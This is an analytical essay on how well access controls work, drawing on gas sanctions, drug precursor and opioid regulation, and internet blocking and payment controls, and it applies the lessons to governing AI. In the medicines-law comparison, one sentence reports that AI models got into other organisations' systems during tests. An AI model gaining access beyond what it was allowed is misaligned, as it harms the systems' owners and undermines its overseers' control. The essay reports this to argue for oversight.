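Deeper cuts to X are harder to make up for. If the producer loses 90% of X, output halves, and restoring output takes 2.7 times as much of everything else. If the producer loses all of X, output is zero however much of everything else it buys. A control that lets a little X through can therefore be far weaker than a complete one.

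Economists measure this flexibility by the elasticity of substitution, which is 0 for the bicycles and 1 for the formula above. Most real cases lie in between, and even a tiny elasticity makes a large difference when the input is a small part of total costs. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), in *The Power of Substitution*, calculate what happens when Germany, which spends about 1% of its national expenditure on natural gas, loses a fifth of its supply. The economy shrinks by 20% if the elasticity is 0, but by only 2.7% if it is 0.05. An elasticity this low protects much less against larger losses. If half the gas disappears, the same formula and elasticity give a fall of 36%.

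The loss of Russian gas tested the theory in Germany in 2022. Germany had been getting 55% of its gas from Russia, and the head of the chemical company BASF asked whether the country wanted to destroy its entire economy by giving that up. Studies paid for by unions and business associations predicted that GDP would fall by 6 to 12%, while Moll, Schularick and several colleagues predicted a fall of 1 to 3%. Russia stopped the flow through its main pipeline to Germany at the end of August. German gas use fell by about 20%, but GDP shrank by only 0.4% in the last quarter of the year and then stagnated. Those figures don't show how Germany would have done with Russian gas, and Moll and colleagues are defending their own forecast, but the predicted losses of 6 to 12% clearly didn't happen.

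Part of the explanation is that Germany bought gas from other countries, whose supply Russia didn't control. Another part is that customers of German firms that depended on gas could buy the same products elsewhere. A German plant may be unable to make ammonia without gas, but a company that needs ammonia can import it. Industry leaders were often right that their own plants had no alternative, but wrong to conclude that the country had none. Assessing a control therefore requires checking whether its target can buy the finished product elsewhere, as well as whether it can replace the input.

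Substitution also needs the right incentives. Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, agrees that the forecast was correct but notes that such predictions assume prices can still rise and prompt people to adapt. The German government let gas prices rise but, according to Brookings' *The power of substitution* (2023), compensated households and businesses with fixed payments based on past gas use, so they still saved money by using less.

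The gas cutoff failed to cripple Germany, but it partly succeeded in hurting industries that use a lot of gas, such as chemicals and glass, where production fell by up to 20%.

### How much of the supply someone must control

Controlling half the supply of an input is rarely enough to control who gets it. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger argue in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (2026) that controlling 95% of an input gives far more power than controlling 85%, because the remaining 15% gives buyers a workable alternative.

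Their formal paper, *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2026), shows why. When a supplier with share ω of a country's foreign purchases in some category withdraws, the effective price of those purchases is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − ω))^(1 / (σ − 1))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between one foreign supplier's product and another's. The paper uses 6 for goods and 1.78 for financial services, because banks and payment systems are hard to swap. Those values give the following price increases.

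| Share withdrawn | Goods | Financial services |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.15 times the old price | 2.4 times |
| 85% | 1.5 times | 11 times |
| 95% | 1.8 times | 47 times |

Losing 95% of foreign suppliers of ordinary goods is expensive but bearable, while losing the same share of foreign suppliers of financial services is nearly as harmful as losing all of them. The formula leaves out domestic production, which would reduce the loss. It also assumes that buyers have had time to adjust their purchases and that the remaining suppliers don't raise prices, so the true cost would probably be higher in the first months of a cutoff.

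### Displacement

When a control makes one channel harder to use, some people give up and others go elsewhere. Suppose 100 illegal sales a month pass through a website, and a block stops 80 of them. If 60% of the blocked sales move to other sites, 48 still take place. Adding the 20 that got past the block gives 68 sales, a fall of 32%. An official who measures only the blocked website will report a fall of 80%.

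Even 32% may be too high. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that where new firms can easily enter a market, rules that bind only established firms may push activity towards less scrupulous providers. In this example, if each displaced sale does two-thirds more harm than before, the 48 displaced sales do as much harm as the original 80, and the block doesn't reduce total harm.

The effect of a control also depends on the type of offender. Casual offenders are more likely to give up, while determined ones look for another route, as drug makers do when they lose a precursor chemical and illegal pharmacies do when they lose a payment service. A control that inconveniences casual offenders can do a lot of good if large numbers of them cause most of the harm. But the average rate of displacement is a poor guide to safety when the concern is one determined attacker.

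### Controls that work for a time

People adapt better to a control when they have more time. A glassmaker probably can't switch its furnaces from gas to fuel oil overnight, but a German firm did it when it had time. Economists call this the Le Chatelier principle, and it means most controls become less effective over time.

A control that weakens can still be worth adopting. Suppose one prevents 80 frauds in its first year, and new workarounds halve its effect every year after that. It prevents 40 frauds in the second year, 20 in the third and 10 in the fourth, and about 160 in total if it lasts indefinitely. If its burden on honest customers is as bad as 15 frauds a year, the government should keep it for three years and then repeal it. Over those three years it prevents 140 frauds, and its burden is as bad as 45. Its weakness in the fourth year is a reason to repeal it, but doesn't show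 that adopting it was a mistake.

Delaying a rare disaster is useful mainly if someone uses the time, for example to develop a vaccine or repair vulnerable software. The target of the controls can use the time too. Russia began building its own payment system and connecting to Chinese ones after the West imposed sanctions over Crimea in 2014. Clayton and colleagues think this helps explain why the much broader financial sanctions of 2022 had a somewhat muted effect.

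Using a chokepoint therefore tends to weaken it. Building an alternative to a cheaper and better supplier looks like a waste of money until a cutoff makes it look like insurance, and then even countries that were never targeted may want one. Clayton and colleagues found that Chinese firms responded to American controls on semiconductors by increasing their own research and development. Even a small alternative can weaken a chokepoint, because the dominant supplier's power falls steeply when it first loses market share. Clayton and colleagues estimate that the United States would lose more financial power if Chinese services grew from 1% to 10% of the market than from any later gain of the same size.

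Clayton and colleagues conclude that a dominant power can keep its influence longer by committing to use it rarely and under known rules. That advice suits a government seeking concessions, because it can often get them by threatening a cutoff. A government trying to prevent harm has to actually refuse some buyers. It can limit refusals to the few it has reason to fear, so that everyone else has little reason to pay for an alternative.

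How long a control lasts also depends on what it controls. Germany has to buy gas every winter, so a supplier can refuse to sell each time. A ban on selling new machines works more slowly because buyers keep the ones they have. If machines last five years and their ages are evenly spread, about a fifth of the original stock wears out each year. A recipe or a computer file never wears out, and one leaked copy can supply everybody. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled against Grokster, a company that distributed file-sharing software, but Zittrain writes that the ruling had no practical impact on the use of such software. People already had the programs, and the newest ones had no central service to shut down.

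### A six-part checklist

Six questions follow from this theory, and they apply to a drug ingredient or a payment service as much as to a computer chip.

| Question | Control works better when |
|---|---|
| **Concentration:** how much of the supply do the controllers hold? | They hold nearly all of it and act together |
| **Visibility:** can the gatekeeper recognise misuse? | A simple check at the point of sale reveals it |
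| **Substitutes:** what else could the target use or buy? | It can replace neither the input nor the finished product |
| **Speed of adaptation:** how soon will workarounds appear? | Alternatives take years to build |
| **Harm to legitimate users:** who else loses access? | Few honest customers need the product, or they can easily prove themselves |
| **Repeat purchase or copy:** must users keep coming back? | They must buy it again and again |

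The answers can't be added up into a score. A single supplier that knows its customers perfectly offers no protection once the product is a file that anyone can copy. A control with many gaps may still be worthwhile against a common crime if it barely burdens honest people.

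## The evidence from drug control

Economists have measured the effects of access controls more often for illegal drugs than for almost anything else, because governments have tried so many controls and because hospitals, police laboratories and coroners record the results. Some controls cut drug use by a third, while others drove users to more dangerous substitutes.

### The chain from chemical to patient

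The UN drug conventions of 1961 and 1971 require governments to license the companies that make and trade listed drugs, and to limit most of those drugs to medical and scientific use. A third convention, from 1988, requires governments to monitor trade in precursors, the chemicals needed to make drugs. These include ephedrine, an ingredient of methamphetamine, and acetic anhydride, which turns morphine into heroin. An exporting country can also notify the importing country before a shipment leaves, so officials can stop a delivery to a company that doesn't exist.

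A legal opioid such as the painkiller oxycodone passes through several more access points. The factory needs a licence, a regulator has to approve the finished medicine, a doctor has to prescribe it and a pharmacist has to check the prescription. Finally, police enforce the criminal law on possession against anyone who holds the drug without a prescription.

Precursors are hard to control because most buyers use them legitimately. Ephedrine and its close relative pseudoephedrine, for example, are cheap and easy to get because the pharmaceutical industry uses so much of them (Petruželka and Barták, 2020, *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market*).

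### How medicines law treats research

Medicines law places few limits on early research. In the United States, a chemist can invent a molecule and test it on cells without asking the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Before giving it to people, a company must send the FDA its laboratory results and a plan for the trial. The trial can start if the FDA doesn't object within 30 days and an ethics board approves it. Early trials usually involve a few dozen volunteers, and later ones hundreds or thousands of patients. The company then needs the FDA's approval to sell the medicine, and since 1962 it has had to prove that the medicine is effective as well as safe.

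The requirements become stricter as more people are exposed to a drug. The strictest one applies just before sale, when the number exposed may rise from thousands to millions.

OxyContin shows how regulators can misjudge a drug's potential for abuse. Purdue Pharma introduced it in 1996 as an oxycodone pill that releases its dose over 12 hours. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) reports that FDA officials at first believed the slow release would make the pill less attractive to people who abuse drugs, and the original label said so. The officials had judged the pill as patients were supposed to take it, but anyone who crushed it got the whole dose at once. Purdue also marketed it for a wide range of conditions, including chronic pain not caused by cancer, and doctors prescribed it widely. In 2007 the company pleaded guilty to misleading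 users about the risk of addiction.

### Cutting off the ingredients of methamphetamine

In mid-1995 the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) shut down two companies that had probably supplied more than half of the precursors used to make methamphetamine in the country. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, compared records from before and after the shutdown, mostly from California. The price of methamphetamine tripled, and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50%, and use among people under arrest fell by 55%. Property and violent crime did not fall substantially, which weakens the case for using such controls mainly to reduce crime.

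The shortage didn't last. The price was back to normal within four months, and purity, hospital admissions and arrests had nearly recovered within eighteen.

It is also unclear how much of the fall the closures caused. A federal law on ephedrine tablets took effect the same year, and other researchers have attributed a very similar fall in California's hospital admissions (48%) to that law. Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray (2025), in *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?*, review both sets of studies and count the law and the closures as separate successes. More likely, the studies attribute the same shortage to different causes.

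Producers recovered partly because each American law left some products unregulated. A 1988 law covered ephedrine and pseudoephedrine in bulk powder but not in tablets. A 1993 law restricted ephedrine tablets. Laws in 1996 and 2000 tightened the limits on other products but exempted pills in blister packs. Producers switched to whatever was still unregulated, and by 2004 many small laboratories were using cold medicine from pharmacies.

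Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted those medicines. Shops had to keep them out of customers' reach and limit how much each person bought, and most had to ask for identification. The states acted at different times, so Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2014), in *Are supply-side drug control efforts effective?*, could compare states with a law to states without one yet. The laws reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36%. But Dobkin and colleagues found almost no change in price, with estimates between a fall of $1.83 and a rise of $2.89 on a gram that cost $49. Drug tests on workers and hospital patients came back positive as often as before.

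Users were buying methamphetamine from elsewhere, mainly Mexico. One study that Giommoni and colleagues review found that the restrictions more than doubled American producers' costs, but that imports prevented 62 to 83% of the price increase that would otherwise have followed. Some laboratory operators also kept producing by sending groups of people from shop to shop, each buying a legal amount.

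Whether the state laws failed depends on their purpose. Home laboratories catch fire and leave toxic waste, so having a third fewer of them was a benefit. If the purpose was to reduce methamphetamine use, the laws failed, and people with colds had to show identification for no benefit.

### Why some precursor controls last longer

Giommoni and colleagues found 26 studies of 37 precursor controls, and 14 of the controls worked by at least some measure. Five of the ten controls on wholesale trade worked, but only seven of the 25 on retail sales did, and some of those seven reduced only the number of laboratories. Large producers don't buy their precursors from pharmacies, so retail controls don't affect them directly. The table gives some of the results for the American market.

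| Control | Drug | Effect | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 US rules on wholesale chemicals | Heroin | Price up 93%, purity down 40% | 2 to 5 years |
| The same rules | Cocaine | Price up 36%, purity down 4% | 1 to 2 years |
| 2003 Canadian rules, first two phases | Methamphetamine | Purity up by 14 to 16 points | Until a third phase in 2004 |
| 2006 US rule on sodium permanganate | Cocaine | Price doubled, use in the past year down 32% | At least 7 years |
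| 2007 closure of a Mexican supplier | Methamphetamine | Use in the past year down 35% | Partial recovery by 2013 |

Controls on methamphetamine usually lost their effect fastest. Its makers can change the recipe or move the laboratory, whereas makers of heroin and cocaine have fewer substitute chemicals and depend on crops. The Canadian rules seem to have made matters worse in the United States, because Mexican producers with a purer product took over the business.

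The cocaine result from 2006 is surprisingly large for a rule on one chemical. Giommoni and colleagues suggest checking it against other countries that get their cocaine from South America, since cocaine should have become scarce there too if the rule caused the shortage. The result needs that check before anyone relies on it, especially because Colombia was seizing a lot of cocaine in the same years.

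Quaaludes, a brand of sedative, did disappear almost completely. A DEA official told PBS that they had once been as big a problem as heroin or cocaine and had gone away "because we beat them". The DEA had persuaded the few countries whose factories made the active ingredient to stop production. Few patients still needed the drug, and amateurs found it hard to make. By contrast, millions of people take pseudoephedrine for colds, and the companies that sell it have fought restrictions.

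### OxyContin and heroin

In 2010 Purdue replaced the original OxyContin pill with one that is hard to crush or dissolve. Nobody else could supply the original, so the change tested what users do when producers can't adapt.

Alpert and colleagues compared states where many people had misused OxyContin before 2010 with states where few had. Until then, heroin deaths had been at nearly identical levels and followed nearly identical trends in the two groups. After 2010, OxyContin misuse fell more in the first group, and heroin deaths rose more. Each percentage-point reduction in OxyContin misuse led to 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. Total overdose deaths didn't change, because the increase in heroin deaths offset the lives saved. In the previous section's displacement calculation, this would be a control that stopped most of the activity it targeted without reducing the harm.

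Alpert and colleagues extended differences between states to the whole country and estimate that the new pill may explain as much as 80% of the threefold rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. Heroin use was already rising slightly before 2010, which some medical researchers raise as an objection, but that doesn't explain why deaths suddenly rose much faster that year, or why they rose most where OxyContin misuse had been common.

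A new pill could still help people who would otherwise have started misusing the old one. Alpert told the American Economic Association that such benefits might appear later. The later evidence is discouraging, though. In *The Evolving Consequences of Oxycontin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, Powell and Pacula (2020) found that over a longer period the reformulation caused illegal drug markets to grow and evolve.

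### Fentanyl: from a finished drug to its ingredients

Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid about 50 times as strong as heroin. *The Fentanyl Crisis* (Felbab-Brown, 2025) attributes its spread in the United States after 2012 to supply, and counts more than a million opioid overdose deaths since fentanyl entered the illegal market. At first, Chinese companies sold it by post. When a government banned one version, a chemist could alter the molecule slightly and sell a version the ban didn't cover.

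In May 2019 China closed this loophole by controlling all fentanyl-like substances as a class, defined by chemical structure. Direct shipments of finished fentanyl to the United States nearly stopped, but Chinese companies sold precursors to Mexican criminal groups, which made the fentanyl. As governments controlled those precursors, producers turned to the chemicals used to make them and to new "designer" precursors with no legal use. Nitazenes, another family of very strong opioids, also appeared on the market. The 2019 rule didn't cover them because their structure differs from fentanyl's. China didn't control them as a class until 2025.

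American overdose deaths rose for four decades, then fell from 105,007 in 2023 to 79,384 in 2024 (Liu, 2026) and, according to provisional figures, to about 70,000 in 2025. *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (Vangelov and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, argues that a major disruption in the fentanyl supply explains much of the fall, and that Chinese action against precursors may have caused the disruption.

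Several kinds of evidence point to a fentanyl shortage. Caulkins and Reuter, in *What's behind the stunning decline in American opioid deaths?*, note that the purity of fentanyl powder began to fall in the second half of 2023 after rising for years. Keith Humphreys, another of the paper's authors, told Michigan Public (2026) that the purity of seized fentanyl fell by about half. The Inter-American Dialogue (2026) reported that complaints about fentanyl shortages on Reddit increased in July 2023 and stayed common through 2024. Deaths also fell in Canada at about the same time, and Reuter told PolitiFact that precursor supply was a likely cause "because that's what the two markets share".

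*Fentanyl Purity and Overdose Decline* (2026), by Nabarun Dasgupta of the University of North Carolina and colleagues, challenges the link between purity and deaths by testing it in four regions of the country. Until September 2023, while national purity was rising, deaths didn't follow it in most regions. Purity and deaths later fell together, but unrelated economic indicators correlated with deaths in the same way. A shared decline over twelve months therefore doesn't establish that purity and deaths are connected.

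According to the notes to the study's data and code (2026), the DEA told its laboratories during 2023 to give priority to seizures of 800 grams or more, which may have made fentanyl look purer than what users were buying. That could have hidden an earlier fall in street purity, so the purity figures can't show whether purity fell before deaths did.

Another study found that fentanyl's shrinking share of drug seizures was associated with less than 10% of the fall in deaths, as Filter reported in *Fentanyl's Prevalence in Drug Seizures Not Linked to Drop in OD Deaths*. This is weaker evidence against a shortage than it appears, because if every packet contained half as much fentanyl, users would take less of it but police would record the same number of packets.

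The rival explanations also have weaknesses. *Exploring the sources of the decline in US drug overdoses* (Midgette and Reuter, 2026) examines naloxone, a medicine that reverses overdoses and that Americans could buy without a prescription from 2023. Only about 9% of pharmacies stocked it, and the share of emergency calls in which somebody had given it before the ambulance arrived rose only from 16% to 20%. Canada had made naloxone available seven years earlier, but its deaths fell at about the same time as America's. Midgette and Reuter give more weight to the spread of xylazine, an animal tranquilliser that dealers mix into fentanyl. It causes severe wounds, and in one set of interviews 46 of 52 people said that xylazine had led them to use less, stop, or change how they took the drug.

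A change in the fentanyl supply probably saved lives, because overdose deaths not involving fentanyl stayed at about 21,000 to 22,000 a year throughout. The evidence that China caused the change is much weaker. Overdose deaths started falling in mid-2023, but China's crackdown began in late 2023, according to official Chinese statements described by PolitiFact. The crackdown may therefore have prolonged the fall, but is very unlikely to have started it.

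### What Schedule I has cost research

Schedule I is the US legal category for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. Congress included heroin, LSD, cannabis and psilocybin (the active ingredient of magic mushrooms) when it created the schedule in 1970, and the DEA added MDMA (ecstasy) in 1985. Scientists may study these drugs only with a special DEA registration, secure storage and a legal supplier.

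In 2013 the pharmacologist David Nutt and two chemists, Leslie King and David Nichols, argued in *Nature Reviews Neuroscience* that strict drug controls had held back brain research and new treatments for decades. Nutt has pointed out that only a handful of British hospitals had a licence to hold the most restricted drugs, though hospitals routinely stock heroin for pain. The American rule is circular, because a drug stays in Schedule I until somebody shows that it has a medical use, and being in Schedule I makes that harder to show.

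The three probably blame the schedules for too much. The main manufacturer of LSD stopped supplying it in the mid-1960s, before Schedule I existed. The 1962 law on medicines required controlled trials, which are difficult when patients can easily tell whether they have taken LSD. Companies also had little reason to pay for trials of drugs whose patents had expired.

Cannabis is a clearer case. From 1968 until 2021, American researchers could legally get the plant from only one farm, at the University of Mississippi. Scientists in Colorado couldn't give volunteers the products sold in local shops, and millions of people were using cannabis that researchers were not allowed to test.

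Governments have since loosened some of these rules. The DEA began to register more cannabis growers in 2021, and a 2022 law set deadlines for decisions on cannabis research. A July 2025 law made a class-wide ban on fentanyl-like substances permanent, but it also lets many scientists start work on Schedule I drugs within weeks of notifying the DEA. Australia has allowed approved psychiatrists to prescribe MDMA and psilocybin since 2023. In the United States, a company completed two large trials of MDMA for post-traumatic stress disorder while the drug was in Schedule I, and the FDA refused approval in 2024 because it wanted better evidence.

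None of these laws banned ideas, so chemists could still publish whatever they liked about LSD. Criminals could use published research too. Nichols wrote in 2011 that makers of street drugs had read his papers and sold one of his compounds, and that several people had died as a result. But the schedules made it hard for legitimate scientists to get the drugs they wanted to study. A government can therefore seriously damage research without restricting it directly, by controlling something researchers need.

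### How far drugs resemble AI

The biggest difference is that people use drugs up, whereas a downloaded AI model never runs out. The 1995 shortage halved hospital admissions because users had to keep buying, so the drug evidence barely applies to open-weight models once somebody has published the weights. It applies better to chips, and best to models that stay on the developer's servers, because customers have to come back for every answer.

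Methamphetamine makers who change their recipe are doing much the same as AI developers who find a training method that needs less compute. In both cases the input is still controlled but matters less. Drug regulators have responded by adding chemicals to the controlled list, usually years late. A regulator who lowers a compute threshold would also be trying to keep up with new methods, and AI methods have been improving faster than methamphetamine recipes.

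Demand for AI also differs from demand for drugs. People who buy heroin want the drug itself, and many will switch to something worse if they can't get what they used before. Most people who pay for AI want help with code or letters. They won't notice if a model refuses to write a phishing email, so there will be no mass of desperate customers to pay for a black market. Access controls on AI will therefore probably work better than the OxyContin result suggests, except against committed criminals, who will look for another model.

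Blunt controls do more harm when a product has many legitimate uses, and in this respect AI is more like a precursor chemical than a drug. Most acetic anhydride goes into products such as cigarette filters and aspirin, so governments track large sales and investigate strange orders instead of banning it. This works best when misuse requires a large quantity. It did little to stop people who bought cold medicine one packet at a time, and someone who wants a model's help with a crime may need only a few answers.

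Medicines law requires the most evidence before sale and leaves early research free, which makes it an appealing model for governing AI. It is based on the assumption that an untested product is harmless while it stays in the laboratory, which isn't always true of AI: OpenAI's and Anthropic's models got into other organisations' systems during tests. The closest equivalent to such tests in medicine is a human trial, which needs permission even though the drug isn't on sale yet. AI rules that closely followed medicines law would therefore also apply to some uses of AI inside the company that made it.

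Drug approval is harder to copy for AI. A medicine stays the same after the FDA approves it, and researchers can count how many patients in a trial recover from one disease. A general-purpose model has no single use to test, and its developer may change it every few weeks. The FDA failed to foresee that people would crush OxyContin, even though the pill did not change and had a stated purpose.

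## The evidence from internet regulation

In the 1990s many lawyers and engineers expected the internet to escape national law, because a website in one country could serve readers in all the others. Governments responded by putting pressure on the companies that provide internet connections, host and list online content, and process payments for it. They didn't take over the internet's protocols, the technical rules for exchanging data between computers, and apart from the encryption controls of that decade they left network research alone. Researchers have measured the effects of several of the controls on companies, and the results are a more direct test of access control than the drug evidence, at least for AI that reaches its users over a network.

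### Where a government can interrupt a connection

*Internet Points of Control* (Zittrain, 2003) divides the path of online data into five stages. Data starts at a source, such as the computer that holds a website, then passes through the source's internet service provider (ISP), the large networks in the middle, and the reader's ISP before reaching the reader. Each company only has to pass the data one step closer to its destination.

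American lawmakers first tried to regulate the sources of online content. In 1996 Congress made it a crime to send indecent material to children online, but the Supreme Court struck the law down a year later because it also kept lawful material from adults. Such rules can work when the source is an established company. For example, federal law requires pornography producers to keep records of their performers' ages, and when Zittrain searched the web for the law's citation in 2002, he found about 113,000 results, mostly statements of compliance. Rules for sources work much less well against individuals, who are numerous and hard to find, or against anyone abroad.

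Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu argued in *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006) that a government can often control a foreign source through companies and property within its borders. In 2000, for example, a French court ordered Yahoo to stop French users from reaching auctions of Nazi memorabilia on its American site. Yahoo replied that this was technically impossible, but experts told the judge that the company could identify most French users by their location. Yahoo also had a French subsidiary that the court could fine, and in early 2001 Yahoo banned the items altogether. Kerr (2007), in *Enforcing Law Online*, found the book's argument persuasive but thought its reliance on anecdotes left out a lot of detail.

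The table lists the main intermediaries that governments have used. A virtual private network (VPN) is a service that makes users appear to be somewhere else.

| Intermediary | What it can refuse to do | Common way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Access provider (ISP) | Connect its customers to a site | Use a VPN, or a copy of the site at a new address |
| Host | Store the site | Move to a host in another country |
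| Search engine | List the site | Follow links from forums |
| Domain registrar | Keep the site's name working | Register another name |
| App store | Distribute the app | Use the website instead |
| Payment firm | Pass on customers' money | Find another bank, or take cryptocurrency |

Lawmakers turned to app stores later than to the other points of control. The Pelican Institute's *When One Adult Site Closes, Another Opens* reports that some American age-verification laws now apply to app stores.

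### Immunity, takedown and ordered blocking

The law can give an intermediary immunity, require it to act on complaints, or make it obey a court order. The best-known immunity is Section 230, the 1996 American law with which Congress overrode the Prodigy decision. Under Section 230, an online service isn't legally the publisher of what its users post, and courts have applied this even when the service ignored a complaint. The service can also remove posts in good faith without becoming liable for the rest. As a result, services no longer risk liability by reviewing what users write, but they also have little legal reason to act on what they find. Section 230 doesn't protect anyone from federal criminal law or copyright claims.

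The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 gives hosts conditional immunity for copyright infringement by their users. A copyright owner sends the host a notice that identifies the infringing file, and the host keeps its immunity if it removes the file promptly. The user who posted the file can object, and the host then restores it after about two weeks unless the owner sues. Hosts don't have to search for infringements, but they must close the accounts of repeat infringers.

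Notice and takedown is fast and cheap, and it can work. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, by Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020), cites a study in which a company used such notices to have pirated e-books removed from search results, and sales of the affected titles rose by 15%. But a host risks a lawsuit if it ignores a valid notice and loses almost nothing if it obeys a bad one. In 2016 Jennifer Urban and two colleagues examined a large sample of mostly automated notices and found that nearly 30% were of questionable validity.

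With ordered blocking, a court decides which sites are illegal and tells ISPs to stop connecting customers to them. Pennsylvania tried this in 2002, with criminal penalties for ISPs that disobeyed. Zittrain thought the law had technical and constitutional flaws, but he expected a refined version to succeed where earlier controls had failed. A federal court struck the law down in 2004. In trying to block fewer than 400 sites with child sexual abuse material, ISPs had also blocked more than a million innocent sites, largely because many websites share one numerical address. Zittrain's prediction about the method fared better than the law, since more than 25 countries had tried blocking piracy sites by 2016.

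### Following the money behind spam

Most spam advertises something for sale, so a spammer depends on a chain of services that ends with a customer's payment. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the link in that chain with the fewest alternatives. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from three months of spam, used software to visit the sites, and bought medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software from the sellers.

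One email advertising Viagra shows how many companies a single sale could involve. A network of hijacked computers sent the email. The online shop it advertised had registered its domain name in Russia, its website was on a server in Brazil, and its payment page was on another in Turkey. A bank in Azerbaijan took the money, and the pills came from a supplier in Chennai, India.

Levchenko and colleagues obtained bank details for 76 purchases, which went through only 13 banks. Three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the goods that the spam advertised. The researchers couldn't buy from every site, so that share is partly an estimate, which assumes that all shops in the same sales network used the same bank. Their purchases supported this assumption with two exceptions.

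The banks were a chokepoint because of their market share and because they were hard to replace. A single Russian registrar had registered almost 40% of the spam-advertised domains, but it was a weaker target because a spammer who lost a domain could get another for less than a dollar. A new server could be rented for as little as $30 a month. Opening a new account to take card payments, however, took days or weeks. Over the next four months many sellers changed banks, but the researchers found only one bank they hadn't already seen.

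Companies whose products the spammers were copying soon tested this idea. They made undercover purchases to find out which bank a seller used, then complained to Visa or another card network, which could fine the bank. For *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) spent two years following 40 networks that sold medicines and software, and completed 429 orders. When a seller stopped using an account, they recorded where the payment for its next sale went.

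| What happened after an account went out of use | No known complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Seller used another account at the same bank | 36% | 11% |
| Seller moved to a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| Researchers could not buy from the seller again | 18% | 21% |

Complaints made sellers change banks much more often, but sellers who had drawn a complaint were barely more likely to disappear. A forced change of bank was still expensive. Banks that accept risky merchants commonly hold back a tenth of each merchant's revenue for three to six months, and a seller whose account closes can lose that money, in many cases more than $1 million.

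The software sellers suffered most. One large manufacturer complained about every network it could find, and then about each new account those networks opened, so even banks that specialised in risky customers had no reason to take them. After complaints, six of 16 software accounts had no successor that the researchers could buy from, compared with eight of 44 without complaints. Those numbers are small, but the sellers' messages to each other support them. One network told its partners that it was closing while it looked for a new bank, and a participant in a Russian-language forum wrote that all such networks had closed.

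Pharmacies held out longer, partly by making undercover purchases harder. Some asked new customers for identity documents, and one seller's partner complained that only about 10% of his orders then went through. Others lied to the card networks about what they sold. When the study began, about 90% of pharmacy sales carried the correct product code, but in its last two months close to 70% carried a false one, such as the code for groceries. Two software networks stopped selling the complaining company's products but kept pirating other companies' software.

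Park (2016) found in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals* that payment controls have also shown promise against people who sell attacks that knock websites offline. These controls work best when customers can choose not to buy. McCoy and colleagues report that software sellers who switched to Bitcoin had little success, because people looking for cheap software won't go to much trouble to pay for it. Ransomware gangs, who lock up a victim's files and demand money, have since done very well with Bitcoin because their victims are desperate.

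### Blocking one piracy site or many

British courts ordered the country's six largest ISPs to block one piracy site in 2012, another 19 in 2013 and 53 more in 2014. Danaher and colleagues used these orders to test whether the number of blocked sites matters. They had records of web visits from a panel of British internet users, which included 24,620 people for the 2014 block. They compared people who had often used the blocked sites with people who had rarely or never used them, because everybody faced the same blocks and there was no unaffected group.

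| Block | Visits to blocked sites | Other piracy sites | Legal streaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012: The Pirate Bay | Down 80 to 95% | Use of similar sites rose | No lasting change |
| 2013: 19 sites | Down 80 to 90% | Use of one type fell, with no clear change in the other | Rose |
| 2014: 53 sites | Down 88% | Fell | Rose |

The two larger blocks led the people affected to use paid legal sites 7 to 12% more. Danaher and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of finding a replacement. People who lose only The Pirate Bay probably know another site already, but when dozens of sites are blocked, they have to look for an unfamiliar one, learn to use it, and risk downloading a virus.

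That explanation is plausible, but the legal alternatives also improved during those years. Netflix opened in Britain only in January 2012, four months before the first block. By late 2014 paid streaming was much more established, so a pirate who lost a favourite site had better legal options. Comparing the three blocks therefore can't separate the effect of blocking more sites from the effect of better legal alternatives.

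Legal viewing didn't replace most of the lost piracy. Among the 122 heaviest users in the 2014 panel, monthly visits to piracy sites of all kinds fell from about 264 to about 78, while visits to legal sites rose from one to about three. Part of the fall would have happened anyway, because people chosen for being unusually active in one period tend to be less active in the next.

*The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Smith and Telang, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, discloses that the film industry's trade association gives money to the centre that carried out the research. Danaher told TorrentFreak that the centre guarantees his right to publish whatever he finds (*Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds*). The researchers also found that the 2012 block failed, a result the film industry is unlikely to have wanted, which is some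 reason to trust their other findings. A 2024 study by some of the same researchers again found that blocking increased legal use.

Removing files has a different effect from blocking a route to them. In 2012 American authorities shut down Megaupload, which stored more than 25 petabytes of mostly pirated material, and two studies found that sales or box-office takings of big films then rose. When German authorities closed Kino.to, a popular site that only linked to films stored elsewhere, new linking sites replaced it and legal viewing didn't increase. Replacing a huge library of films takes far more time and money than copying a list of links.

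### Age checks and the sites that ignored them

In January 2023 Louisiana began requiring age checks on websites where more than a third of the content is pornographic. More than 20 other states passed similar laws, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the one in Texas. Of the two largest sites, Pornhub obeyed and XVideos, which is based in the Czech Republic, did not.

Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026), in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, used Google searches to study what users did. For the states with a law, they estimated how searches would have developed without one, based on states that had none. They published their hypotheses and method in advance, which makes it harder to choose the results that look best. In the three months after a law took effect, they found that:

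- searches for Pornhub fell by 51%
- searches for XVideos rose by 48.1%
- searches for VPNs rose by 23.6%

The fall of 51% doesn't measure how many people refused to prove their age. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, explains that Pornhub checked ages in Louisiana but withdrew from almost every other state with an age-verification law. In most states with a law, therefore, even adults willing to show identification couldn't use the site.

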